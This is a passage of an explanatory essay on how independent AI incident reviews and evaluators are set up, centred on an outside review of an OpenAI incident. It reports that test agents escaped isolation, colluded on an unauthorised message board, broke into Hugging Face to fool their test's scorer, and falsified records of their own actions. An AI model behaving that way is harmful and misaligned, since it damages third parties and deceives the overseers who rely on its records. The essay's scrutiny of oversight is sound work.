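The chairman of the Rogers Commission, which the House members had held up as their model of independence, had tried to tone down criticism of NASA. CBS News notes that some people thought the commission's report was too easy on the agency's managers. The Columbia board was formally much less independent at first, but it still examined NASA's management at length. Congressional pressure may have led it to do so, or Gehman might have done the same under the original charter.

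### Insiders explain and others decide

In all these investigations, people from the organisation at fault explained how its systems worked, and others had all or most of the say in the final judgement. The NTSB separates explaining from judging most strictly. The shuttle inquiries let a few people with NASA ties help make the judgement, but kept them in a minority.

On an NTSB-style team, Petra would explain what a normal alert looks like and help find the relevant transcripts. Somebody else would lead her group and decide what it requested, so she couldn't avoid requesting a log that might embarrass her flatmate. She would sign the factual notes and leave before anyone discussed whether a week was too long for the failure to go unnoticed. This arrangement deals with some of the early influence that recusal misses. The review would keep most of her knowledge, but the people writing the analysis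 would have to interpret ambiguous evidence without her help.

The analysts would need to understand AI systems well enough to notice when Petra's explanation was incomplete. According to RAND, the NTSB struggled with this even though it has its own investigators. If the analysts had to accept whatever Petra told them, she would in effect be writing their conclusions. A board like the NTSB for AI would face this difficulty because it would have to hire its analysts from the same small field.

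### Why famous inquiries are weak evidence

These cases show that the arrangement is workable, since companies have tolerated it for decades, but they can't show that it causes good findings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inquiries reach sound conclusions 80% of the time if they keep insiders out of the analysis and 60% of the time otherwise. The probability that four randomly chosen inquiries are all sound would be 0.8⁴, or 41%, with insiders kept out and 0.6⁴, or 13%, without that rule. Four successes would therefore favour keeping insiders out by about three to one, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

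However, famous inquiries are not a random sample. If people mostly remember the ones that reached sound conclusions, four famous inquiries would probably all be sound under either arrangement, and their success would be almost no evidence of which is better. Some failures also stay hidden. Investigators eventually learned about Boeing's fuel tank study, but nobody knows how many other studies never surfaced.

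The NTSB also has advantages other than keeping parties out of the analysis. It has subpoena powers, public meetings, physical wreckage and parties with opposing interests. Any of these could explain its good reputation, just as any part of the Gujarat reforms could explain the more accurate pollution readings. The effect of the Columbia inquiry's charter is also hard to isolate, because there was no second inquiry with a different charter to compare it with.

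It is also hard to judge how good the findings are. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 83% of the more than 12,000 safety recommendations the NTSB had issued since 1967 led to acceptable improvements. But a recommendation can be easy to accept because it is vague or cheap to carry out. The agency had begun to work more closely with regulators when drafting its recommendations, and critics feared that this would weaken them. Weaker recommendations could raise the acceptance rate.

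A better test would be to give the same factual record to two teams of analysts, one with insiders and one without, and compare their conclusions. The NTSB already publishes its factual reports separately from its analysis, so researchers could try this on old crashes whose causes later evidence has settled. To try it on an AI incident, they would need the lab to release the transcripts.

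## The outside review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts. In July 2026, agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment, communicated with each other without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents took part in the communication and about 700 in the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their test. Wijk and colleagues published their review of the agents' behaviour on August 26 and were unusually open about how much they had depended on OpenAI.

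### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined them as a METR contractor, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. On July 29, they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
- What instructions had the agents received?
- What were their main actions, and in what order?
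- How did the agents reason, and how did that change over time?
- Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate to a significant extent, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had proposed in a post on investigating AI incidents. But the agreement left out three topics from that post: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and how it could be corrected. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies.

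OpenAI limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the reviewers read dated from July 7 or later. The review did not cover agents communicating without permission during training, which they had been doing since May, or breaking further into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

The review's terms permitted questions almost entirely about the agents and excluded many about the company. A reviewer who wanted to protect OpenAI would have been most tempted to do so when judging its monitoring or its response to early warnings, but the terms didn't require anyone to judge either. A reviewer with no ties to OpenAI would have had to leave out the same questions.

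### How two days became six

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, although METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The reviewers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data. They also spoke to nine of the company's researchers in some depth.

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Late on the last day, it supplied the full contents of the agents' main message board. The reviewers drew no confident conclusions in their first draft because they didn't know what the selection of transcripts had left out.

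On August 3, the reviewers proposed a broader set of data, but offered to publish without it as long as they could describe the limitation. OpenAI accepted, explaining that the full data would take much longer to assemble, and hosted them again on August 5 and 6 so they could learn how it had compiled the existing data. The reviewers then tested how complete their transcripts were. From a random sample of 100 messages, they picked out 15 about the attack and could trace only three to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

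OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts using a simpler search, and the reviewers returned on August 15 and 16. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and identified the probable agent behind another six.

The findings changed on the last visit, when the reviewers first learned that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote that the reviewers' understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly". The falsification occurred in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the reviewers found was a small test. A review that ended after two days could easily have missed it.

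OpenAI widened the reviewers' access twice, though it didn't have to. The reviewers also had some leverage, because OpenAI had agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work. Their second draft warned that they might have missed important events, which would have made OpenAI look bad if published. The warning may have encouraged OpenAI to provide more data, but it would have had less effect on a company content with an inconclusive review.

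### What OpenAI supplied and what it held back

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The reviewers had no access to this model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

The reviewers couldn't run the model again with one condition changed because it had been locked away, a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model. This most weakened their answer to OpenAI's own question, about the nature of the test. They concluded that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible and agents stuck on one searched widely for ways to cheat. An experiment with only solvable tasks could have shown how much the impossible ones mattered. The answer matters to OpenAI's reputation because it affects how much of the incident can be attributed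 to the company's training rather than the test.

Under METR's usual policy, the reviewers refused payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $22,000 per reviewer for each day on site. None of this was income, and they couldn't have analysed so much data in the time without it. But they depended on OpenAI to keep the analysis going. The company raised their usage limit tenfold over the three visits and turned off safety filters that had initially interfered with the work. By refusing to do either, OpenAI could have delayed the review even if it redacted nothing.

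OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the review's scope and terms. The reviewers quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private version. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The reviewers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts.

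The report states on its first page that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the reviewers' conclusions, except where noted. This helps readers interpret gaps in the report, but it covers only what mattered to the conclusions the reviewers were allowed to draw. Details of the model's training would matter a great deal to someone asking why the agents behaved as they did.

### The footnote on working relationships

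In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies. They also knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions on the questions in scope.

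This footnote is more informative than most disclosures because the reviewers acknowledge an effect and identify the stages at which it occurred. Readers can also guess the direction of the effect, since both concerns favour gentler wording. But they can't tell how large it was, because the footnote gives no example of a passage the reviewers softened or dropped.

The reviewers are probably sincere in their confidence, but so were the agents in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments, who greatly underestimated how much their role had biased them. The reviewers' assurance also applies only to the questions in scope, and wanting to stay on good terms with OpenAI might have made them more willing to accept that scope.

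The two concerns in the footnote call for different remedies. A reviewer's reliance on good relationships is a form of access dependence, so an appointing body could look for someone who relies on them less. But the fear of discouraging companies could influence even a reviewer who had no ties to OpenAI and never wanted another invitation. Suppose a blunt passage adds v to the public value of her report, but reduces by p the chance that an outsider reviews each of the next n incidents. If each of those reviews would be worth V, a reviewer who cares only about the public will cut the passage when

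v < npV

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the passage is worth 5 and each later review is worth 100. If there are ten later incidents and the passage lowers the chance of each review by one percentage point, keeping it loses 10 on average, so she cuts it. If every reviewer reasons this way, all their reports lose their bluntest passages, and each review becomes less valuable. Choosing reviewers with fewer ties wouldn't solve this, because the problem comes from companies' freedom to refuse reviewers. If the law required companies to admit them, the passage would have almost no effect on the chance of later reviews.

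### An analyst that had taken part

The reviewers could not have read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the 1,300 or so transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years. So the reviewers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages. The reviewers themselves read many of the messages and some transcript excerpts, most of which Sol had selected.

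Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, which accountants would call a self-review threat. Because Sol was OpenAI's own product, using it was also a little like letting engineers from a party to an NTSB investigation write the first draft of the analysis.

Wijk and colleagues found that Sol's accounts often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers had another Sol agent check the case, it replied that the summary might have been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change. A second opinion from the same model adds little if both opinions share a bias, and the same is true of a panel of like-minded insiders.

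It isn't clear that Sol was charitable because of any connection to the agents. Most of the transcripts came from the other model, and Sol might be just as charitable towards anything it summarises. Researchers could test this by giving the same transcripts to models from several developers and checking whether each is more charitable towards agents from its own family. If they are all equally charitable, using another company's model would not fix the problem.

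The reviewers checked some of Sol's work by hand, but this couldn't reveal anything Sol had failed to flag. They also read some randomly chosen extracts, which works well for finding common behaviour but not rare behaviour. If 1% of transcripts contain something important, reading 30 at random gives only a 26% chance of finding an example, and a 95% chance requires reading about 300. When the reviewers used Sol to search for falsified records, it missed several, including some by the agent that had started the main message board.

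Sol may also have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were, so its errors did not all favour them. The reviewers noticed no specific lie, but they couldn't rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. This matters more for the explanation of why agents joined the attack, which depends heavily on which passages of reasoning Sol selected, than for the message counts, which someone with the data could redo using a simple program.

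### Precedent or warning

Wijk and colleagues called the review an excellent precedent for third-party investigations. They praised OpenAI for bringing them in during its own investigation, sharing unredacted transcripts and making busy staff available. Jackson and Ford also credited the company for inviting outsiders, and described the three reviewers as among the most respected people in their field.

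They objected that a company with so much at stake had chosen the reviewers and controlled the evidence. They also thought three people and six days were far too few for an incident of this size, and reported that Greenblatt had half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". In September, the New York Times published similar criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at a policy research nonprofit. Khlaaf pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have intellectual property to protect, according to AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

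Some online commenters went further, arguing that no other industry would call a review independent if the company could redact it. One thought the reviewers should have publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused to widen the scope. Withdrawing might have protected their reputation, and threatening to withdraw might have won better terms. But if OpenAI had still refused and the reviewers had left, the public would have had less information about how the agents behaved.

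These judgements differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. The review was a clear improvement on an account written by OpenAI alone, but it fell well short of an air accident investigation, in which investigators can demand records and decide what to publish. The critics mainly objected to the review's terms and methods, and their objections don't show that any particular finding was wrong.

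The reviewers' praise for OpenAI is weaker evidence than their account of the review's limitations. They wanted to encourage other companies to invite outsiders, which gave them a reason to praise OpenAI whether or not the terms were good, and to play down the limitations. They still described the limitations at length. According to Jackson and Ford, Cotra wrote after publication that nobody should have to rely on companies volunteering to share data or bring in investigators.

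### What OpenAI's own report covered

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day, along with a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which described the outside review as independent. The company's account covered a longer period and more subjects:

| Subject | Outside review | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised communication in May and June | Out of scope, apart from brief background | Covered |
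| The attack on Hugging Face | Covered | Covered |
| How the agents reasoned and collaborated | Covered in depth | Covered more briefly |
| Warnings before the attack | Out of scope | Covered |
| Later break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Out of scope | Covered |
| How training contributed | Out of scope | Partly covered |
| Planned remedies | Out of scope | Covered |
| How OpenAI responds to alignment incidents | Out of scope | Mostly left to a continuing review |

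OpenAI disclosed several missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board. On June 27, staff traced an alert to the hacking test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days later.

These admissions are fairly credible because they make OpenAI look bad, but its more flattering claims need closer scrutiny. For example, OpenAI concluded that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had used hindsight from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the system it tested included those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence that it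 would catch a different one.

The outside reviewers had no mandate to check such claims and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Hugging Face was better placed to contradict OpenAI because it had its own records and no reason to protect OpenAI. However, those records couldn't show what had happened inside OpenAI.

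The technical report also omitted the exact prompt that OpenAI gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. It contained no code snippets, whereas Hugging Face had published specific lines of code in its own account. The report did quote at least one of the agents' messages, and OpenAI's shorter post quoted several more.

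Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because the outside reviewers worked from data that OpenAI supplied and their work informed the company's own analysis.

### The dismissals

News broke on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the review, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the incident investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

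OpenAI accused the dismissed safety researchers of mishandling sensitive information. The company described a pattern of misconduct and clear policy violations, but it did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On October 9, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

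According to Korbak, however, OpenAI said in a meeting, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the company was still developing its policies during the unprecedented investigation, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them as they stood.

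The letter gives a different account for each of the other two. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

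The two sides' accounts of Korbak's dismissal could both be partly true. He might have told METR something he wasn't supposed to, which OpenAI could call mishandling information and he could call doing his job. To judge who was right, an outsider would need to see the policies in force that summer and what Korbak told METR.

### Staff who speak to reviewers

Korbak and colleagues warned that the dismissals had made remaining staff afraid to speak. They had just lost their own jobs and wanted OpenAI to change course, so their letter is not neutral evidence. But the dismissals could make staff more cautious even if all three were justified. Employees who don't know exactly what the dismissed staff did wrong have to avoid anything that might resemble it, such as a frank conversation with METR. OpenAI also sent an internal memo about the dismissals, which may have made the rules clearer.

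The dismissals came about five weeks after the review appeared, so they can't have affected what staff told Wijk and colleagues. But they could affect the next review, because outsiders who can't search a company's systems depend on its staff to tell them what data exists and how the company selected it. In this review, several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which was outside the review's dates. A nervous employee might not have mentioned it.

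Engineers who help the NTSB have a clearer rule: they tell the investigator before their own company. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help cautious staff, but requiring a manager's approval for every conversation could make reviewers less likely to hear information the company would prefer to withhold.

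The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside evaluators. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with such access would talk to OpenAI's staff far more often than three visitors could in six days, and much of what they learned would depend on how freely the staff felt they could speak.

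## How closely AI evaluators are tied to the companies they assess

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as their own employees. Most of the organisations they have since chosen are small, and many of their staff already know people at the companies. METR has about 35 employees (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that sets standards for its own field (Transluce, *Governance*). The evaluators have published much of what outsiders know about their ties to the companies, and critics have pieced together more from biographies and funding records.

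### Staff who move between companies and evaluators

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had all worked elsewhere in the field. According to the open letter by Korbak and colleagues, Korbak came from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that studies misaligned behaviour in AI models. Wang interned at OpenAI, then led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper together on monitoring models' written reasoning.

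In November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Apollo's staff may have to assess work that a founding member of Apollo did at OpenAI. They could be lenient because they know him, or harsh because OpenAI dismissed him.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces similar careers among the forum's twelve member organisations. Before co-founding Guidelight, a member organisation, Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. If an appointing body asked Transluce for a second opinion on METR's work, it would be consulting an organisation that a METR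 board member once advised.

These examples can't show what share of evaluators have worked at an AI company, because Bak-Coleman was looking for connections and three dismissed researchers are not a random sample.

### Friends, offices and funders

Social ties are harder to trace, but METR acknowledged in a statement, quoted by Gyges, that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It added that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some of those companies' staff.

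Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they are auditing. METR's statement doesn't list which staff have friends at which company, so readers can't use it to determine whether that comparison is fair. To judge an assessment, a reader would need to know whether the people who wrote it were close to the people whose work they assessed.

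Evaluators have different funding policies. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones, according to its website. Other donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. METR does accept free use of companies' models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars and considers incompatible with independence. METR could probably afford to pay for some of this use, but only a company can grant access to its unreleased models, so METR may depend more on the company's permission than on getting the access free.

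Transluce accepts donations from AI companies' employees. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. None of the revenue came from the companies themselves, and the donors attached no restrictions, though they can stop giving. A reader worried about this funding might expect Transluce to be too harsh on OpenAI, because most of these donations came from employees of its rival, Anthropic.

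Shared funders create a less direct tie. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main funders have invested in Anthropic, as Gyges explains. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges thinks METR has mostly cut that tie, but notes that it recently received $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects an unspoken understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits having no proof.

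Some of the investors may have moved their shares into charitable funds, as Bak-Coleman expects defenders to point out. They could then no longer profit personally, but the funds would still have more to give away if the shares rose. The effect on any one evaluator would usually be small. In a made-up example, a foundation has $10 billion, 30% of it in Anthropic shares, and an evaluator receives 0.5% of whatever the foundation gives away. A critical report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the foundation $150 million and, eventually, the evaluator $750,000. An annoyed funder could hurt the evaluator more by cancelling the whole grant. But many of these funders give money because they worry about AI, and might be more annoyed by a report that played down a danger.

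In late 2024, OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI's staff did not publicly explain until January 2025 that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. They said their agreement with OpenAI had prevented them from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. This didn't prove that the score was wrong, but readers couldn't take the tie into account when the score was announced. An evaluator can't keep a promise to disclose conflicts of interest if it has signed a contract that forbids disclosure.

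### The rules evaluators and companies have written

METR aims to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Its conflict policy includes a test, quoted by Bak-Coleman, in which staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person involved contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust the result materially less after reading them. The test resembles the accountants' idea of a reasonable and informed third party, but METR's own staff have to imagine what that person would think. People who share an office with AI company employees may find friendships with them more ordinary than a stranger would.

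Transluce's more specific policy bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. This includes interests held through a spouse, partner or dependant. With each evaluation, Transluce discloses any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or the employees of either. But a donor counts as an employee only if they worked for the developer when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic last year with a large shareholding could make a donation that Transluce would not have to include in the percentages it discloses.

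Companies have also begun to set criteria for their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in assessing the most advanced models, including knowledge of how tests can go wrong. It also lists independence, which means that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for any embedded evaluator, since its staff need the company's systems to do their work.

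AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets the most demanding conditions. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several people who work for evaluators. It states that an AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it or make payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should also have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Companies are free to ignore these demands.

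### AEF-1 and its critic

The forum had already published a more detailed standard, AEF-1, in December 2025, along with a checklist for evaluators. People involved in the forum pointed Bak-Coleman to it after the first article appeared in November 2026. Bak-Coleman replied on December 3 with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which argues that the standard misses most of the ties that matter. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, and roughly a third of its 39 references are to its authors' own work. Bak-Coleman found that it does not engage with the long history of research on conflicts of interest in other fields.

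The objection to section 2.4(5) is the most convincing. The section's employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the company under assessment or its direct competitors. Petra resigned fourteen months ago, so she has no conflict by that test. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the past 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples of ties this question misses. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered the same model.

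The job talks are the most serious of these, because the credit analysts whom Cornaggia and colleagues studied inflated their ratings of companies they were about to join. But Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own list of disclosures in the assessment. METR disclosed them even though it had correctly answered "No" to the narrow question about current employment. Section 2.4 also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts clearly, which surely covers a pending job offer. The checklist therefore relies on evaluators to volunteer job talks that its employment question doesn't cover, and a less conscientious evaluator can exploit that gap.

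Section 2.2 prohibits the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially but, as Bak-Coleman points out, it doesn't rule out control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, section 2.4(3) would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, so this case only illustrates what the rule permits. US heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panellist with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

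The standard also covers only some of an evaluator's family. It counts shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant, but in Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares to his sister and none of the checklist's questions reveals the gift. US auditing rules at least count a sibling's job at the client if the job influences the accounts. Friends are harder to define, but one question about whether any evaluator lives with, or is close to, someone whose work they are judging would identify Petra's main conflict.

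Two further objections are that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of future access and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The first is true of any code that binds only evaluators, because the company decides whom to invite back. Evaluators can still acknowledge this concern, as Wijk and colleagues did in their footnote on the Hugging Face review. The second would be easier to fix. Evaluators could ask large donors about their investments, though they might have trouble checking the answers.

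Requirement 2.3 of AEF-1 has a further weakness. It obliges evaluators to publish and follow a conflict policy, but a reader who knows only that an evaluator follows AEF-1 doesn't know how strict that policy is. METR's policy forbids donations from current employees of leading AI companies, while Transluce, whose policy is designed to be consistent with the requirement, received 38% of its 2025 revenue from such employees.

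Bak-Coleman goes further and describes the evaluations as clearly captured by the industry. The examples don't establish this, because they show that some evaluators have ties to the industry but not that those evaluators got any finding wrong.

### What the embedded agreements allow

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto the publication of their conclusions. That is a significant right, but Anthropic can still remove evidence from what they publish. Its power over METR's text differed across three of METR's publications in the autumn of 2026:

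| Publication | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September: tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Test scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |
| October: review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | The internal version of that report | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions and some minor changes |
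| November: assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review, began before the new arrangement. Anthropic had the most power over that text but redacted nothing, while it redacted a great deal from the November assessment, over which it had less power, probably because METR had seen far more by then. An evaluator that reads only a risk report has few secrets to reveal, but one with an employee's access will base its conclusions on material the company wants to protect. Greater access can therefore make a verdict better informed but harder for readers to check.

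METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is more informative than silent deletion. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them. METR's social ties and one evaluator's job talks matter most for this kind of judgement.

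The forum's letter would limit redactions to intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would put a time limit on the process. The intellectual property exception may be too broad for the limits to help much, because Reuters' sources said that the companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Soon before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

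Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving evaluators from Accenture, a large consulting company, access comparable to an employee's. This would let them watch models develop during training and speak directly to staff. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for its own assessment and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

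METR and Accenture have different conflicts. METR receives no cash from the companies, but access to their models is central to its work. Accenture has enough other clients to survive without Anthropic's goodwill, but the managers of its evaluation business might not want to lose such a large contract. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so an alarming report could discourage those customers. The letter's ban on other significant business with the AI company might exclude Accenture, depending on whether a joint investment counts as significant business.

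METR's policy is to refuse payment from OpenAI, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations for anyone as of November 3, 2026. Any dependence these two have on OpenAI comes mainly from the access it gives them. Goodfire, unlike the other two, is a company with investors.

Contact with staff may be the most fragile part of these agreements. The forum called for candid one-to-one conversations in its letter, but Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded teams at work. An engineer who knew about OpenAI's dismissals would probably say less with a colleague listening.

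Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company. Pham-Kanter tentatively found that ties to one drug company bias committee members more than ties to several do, which gives some reason to hesitate before requiring exclusive ties.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

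METR has published enough reviews of Anthropic's risk reports for readers to see how it treats a company it knows well. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR had read Anthropic's unredacted report, questioned key employees and seen an internal critique by another Anthropic team.

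METR's main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without revealing them in its written reasoning. An early draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, which is a good reason for the list to shrink, but readers who see only the final list can't tell whether METR also dropped any objections to avoid conflict.

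METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

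METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had considered only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic planned to correct its report, and METR wrote an updated review to match, but advised readers to rely on the original review. This advice kept Anthropic's mistakes in view after the company had agreed to fix them, which an evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would have had little reason to do.

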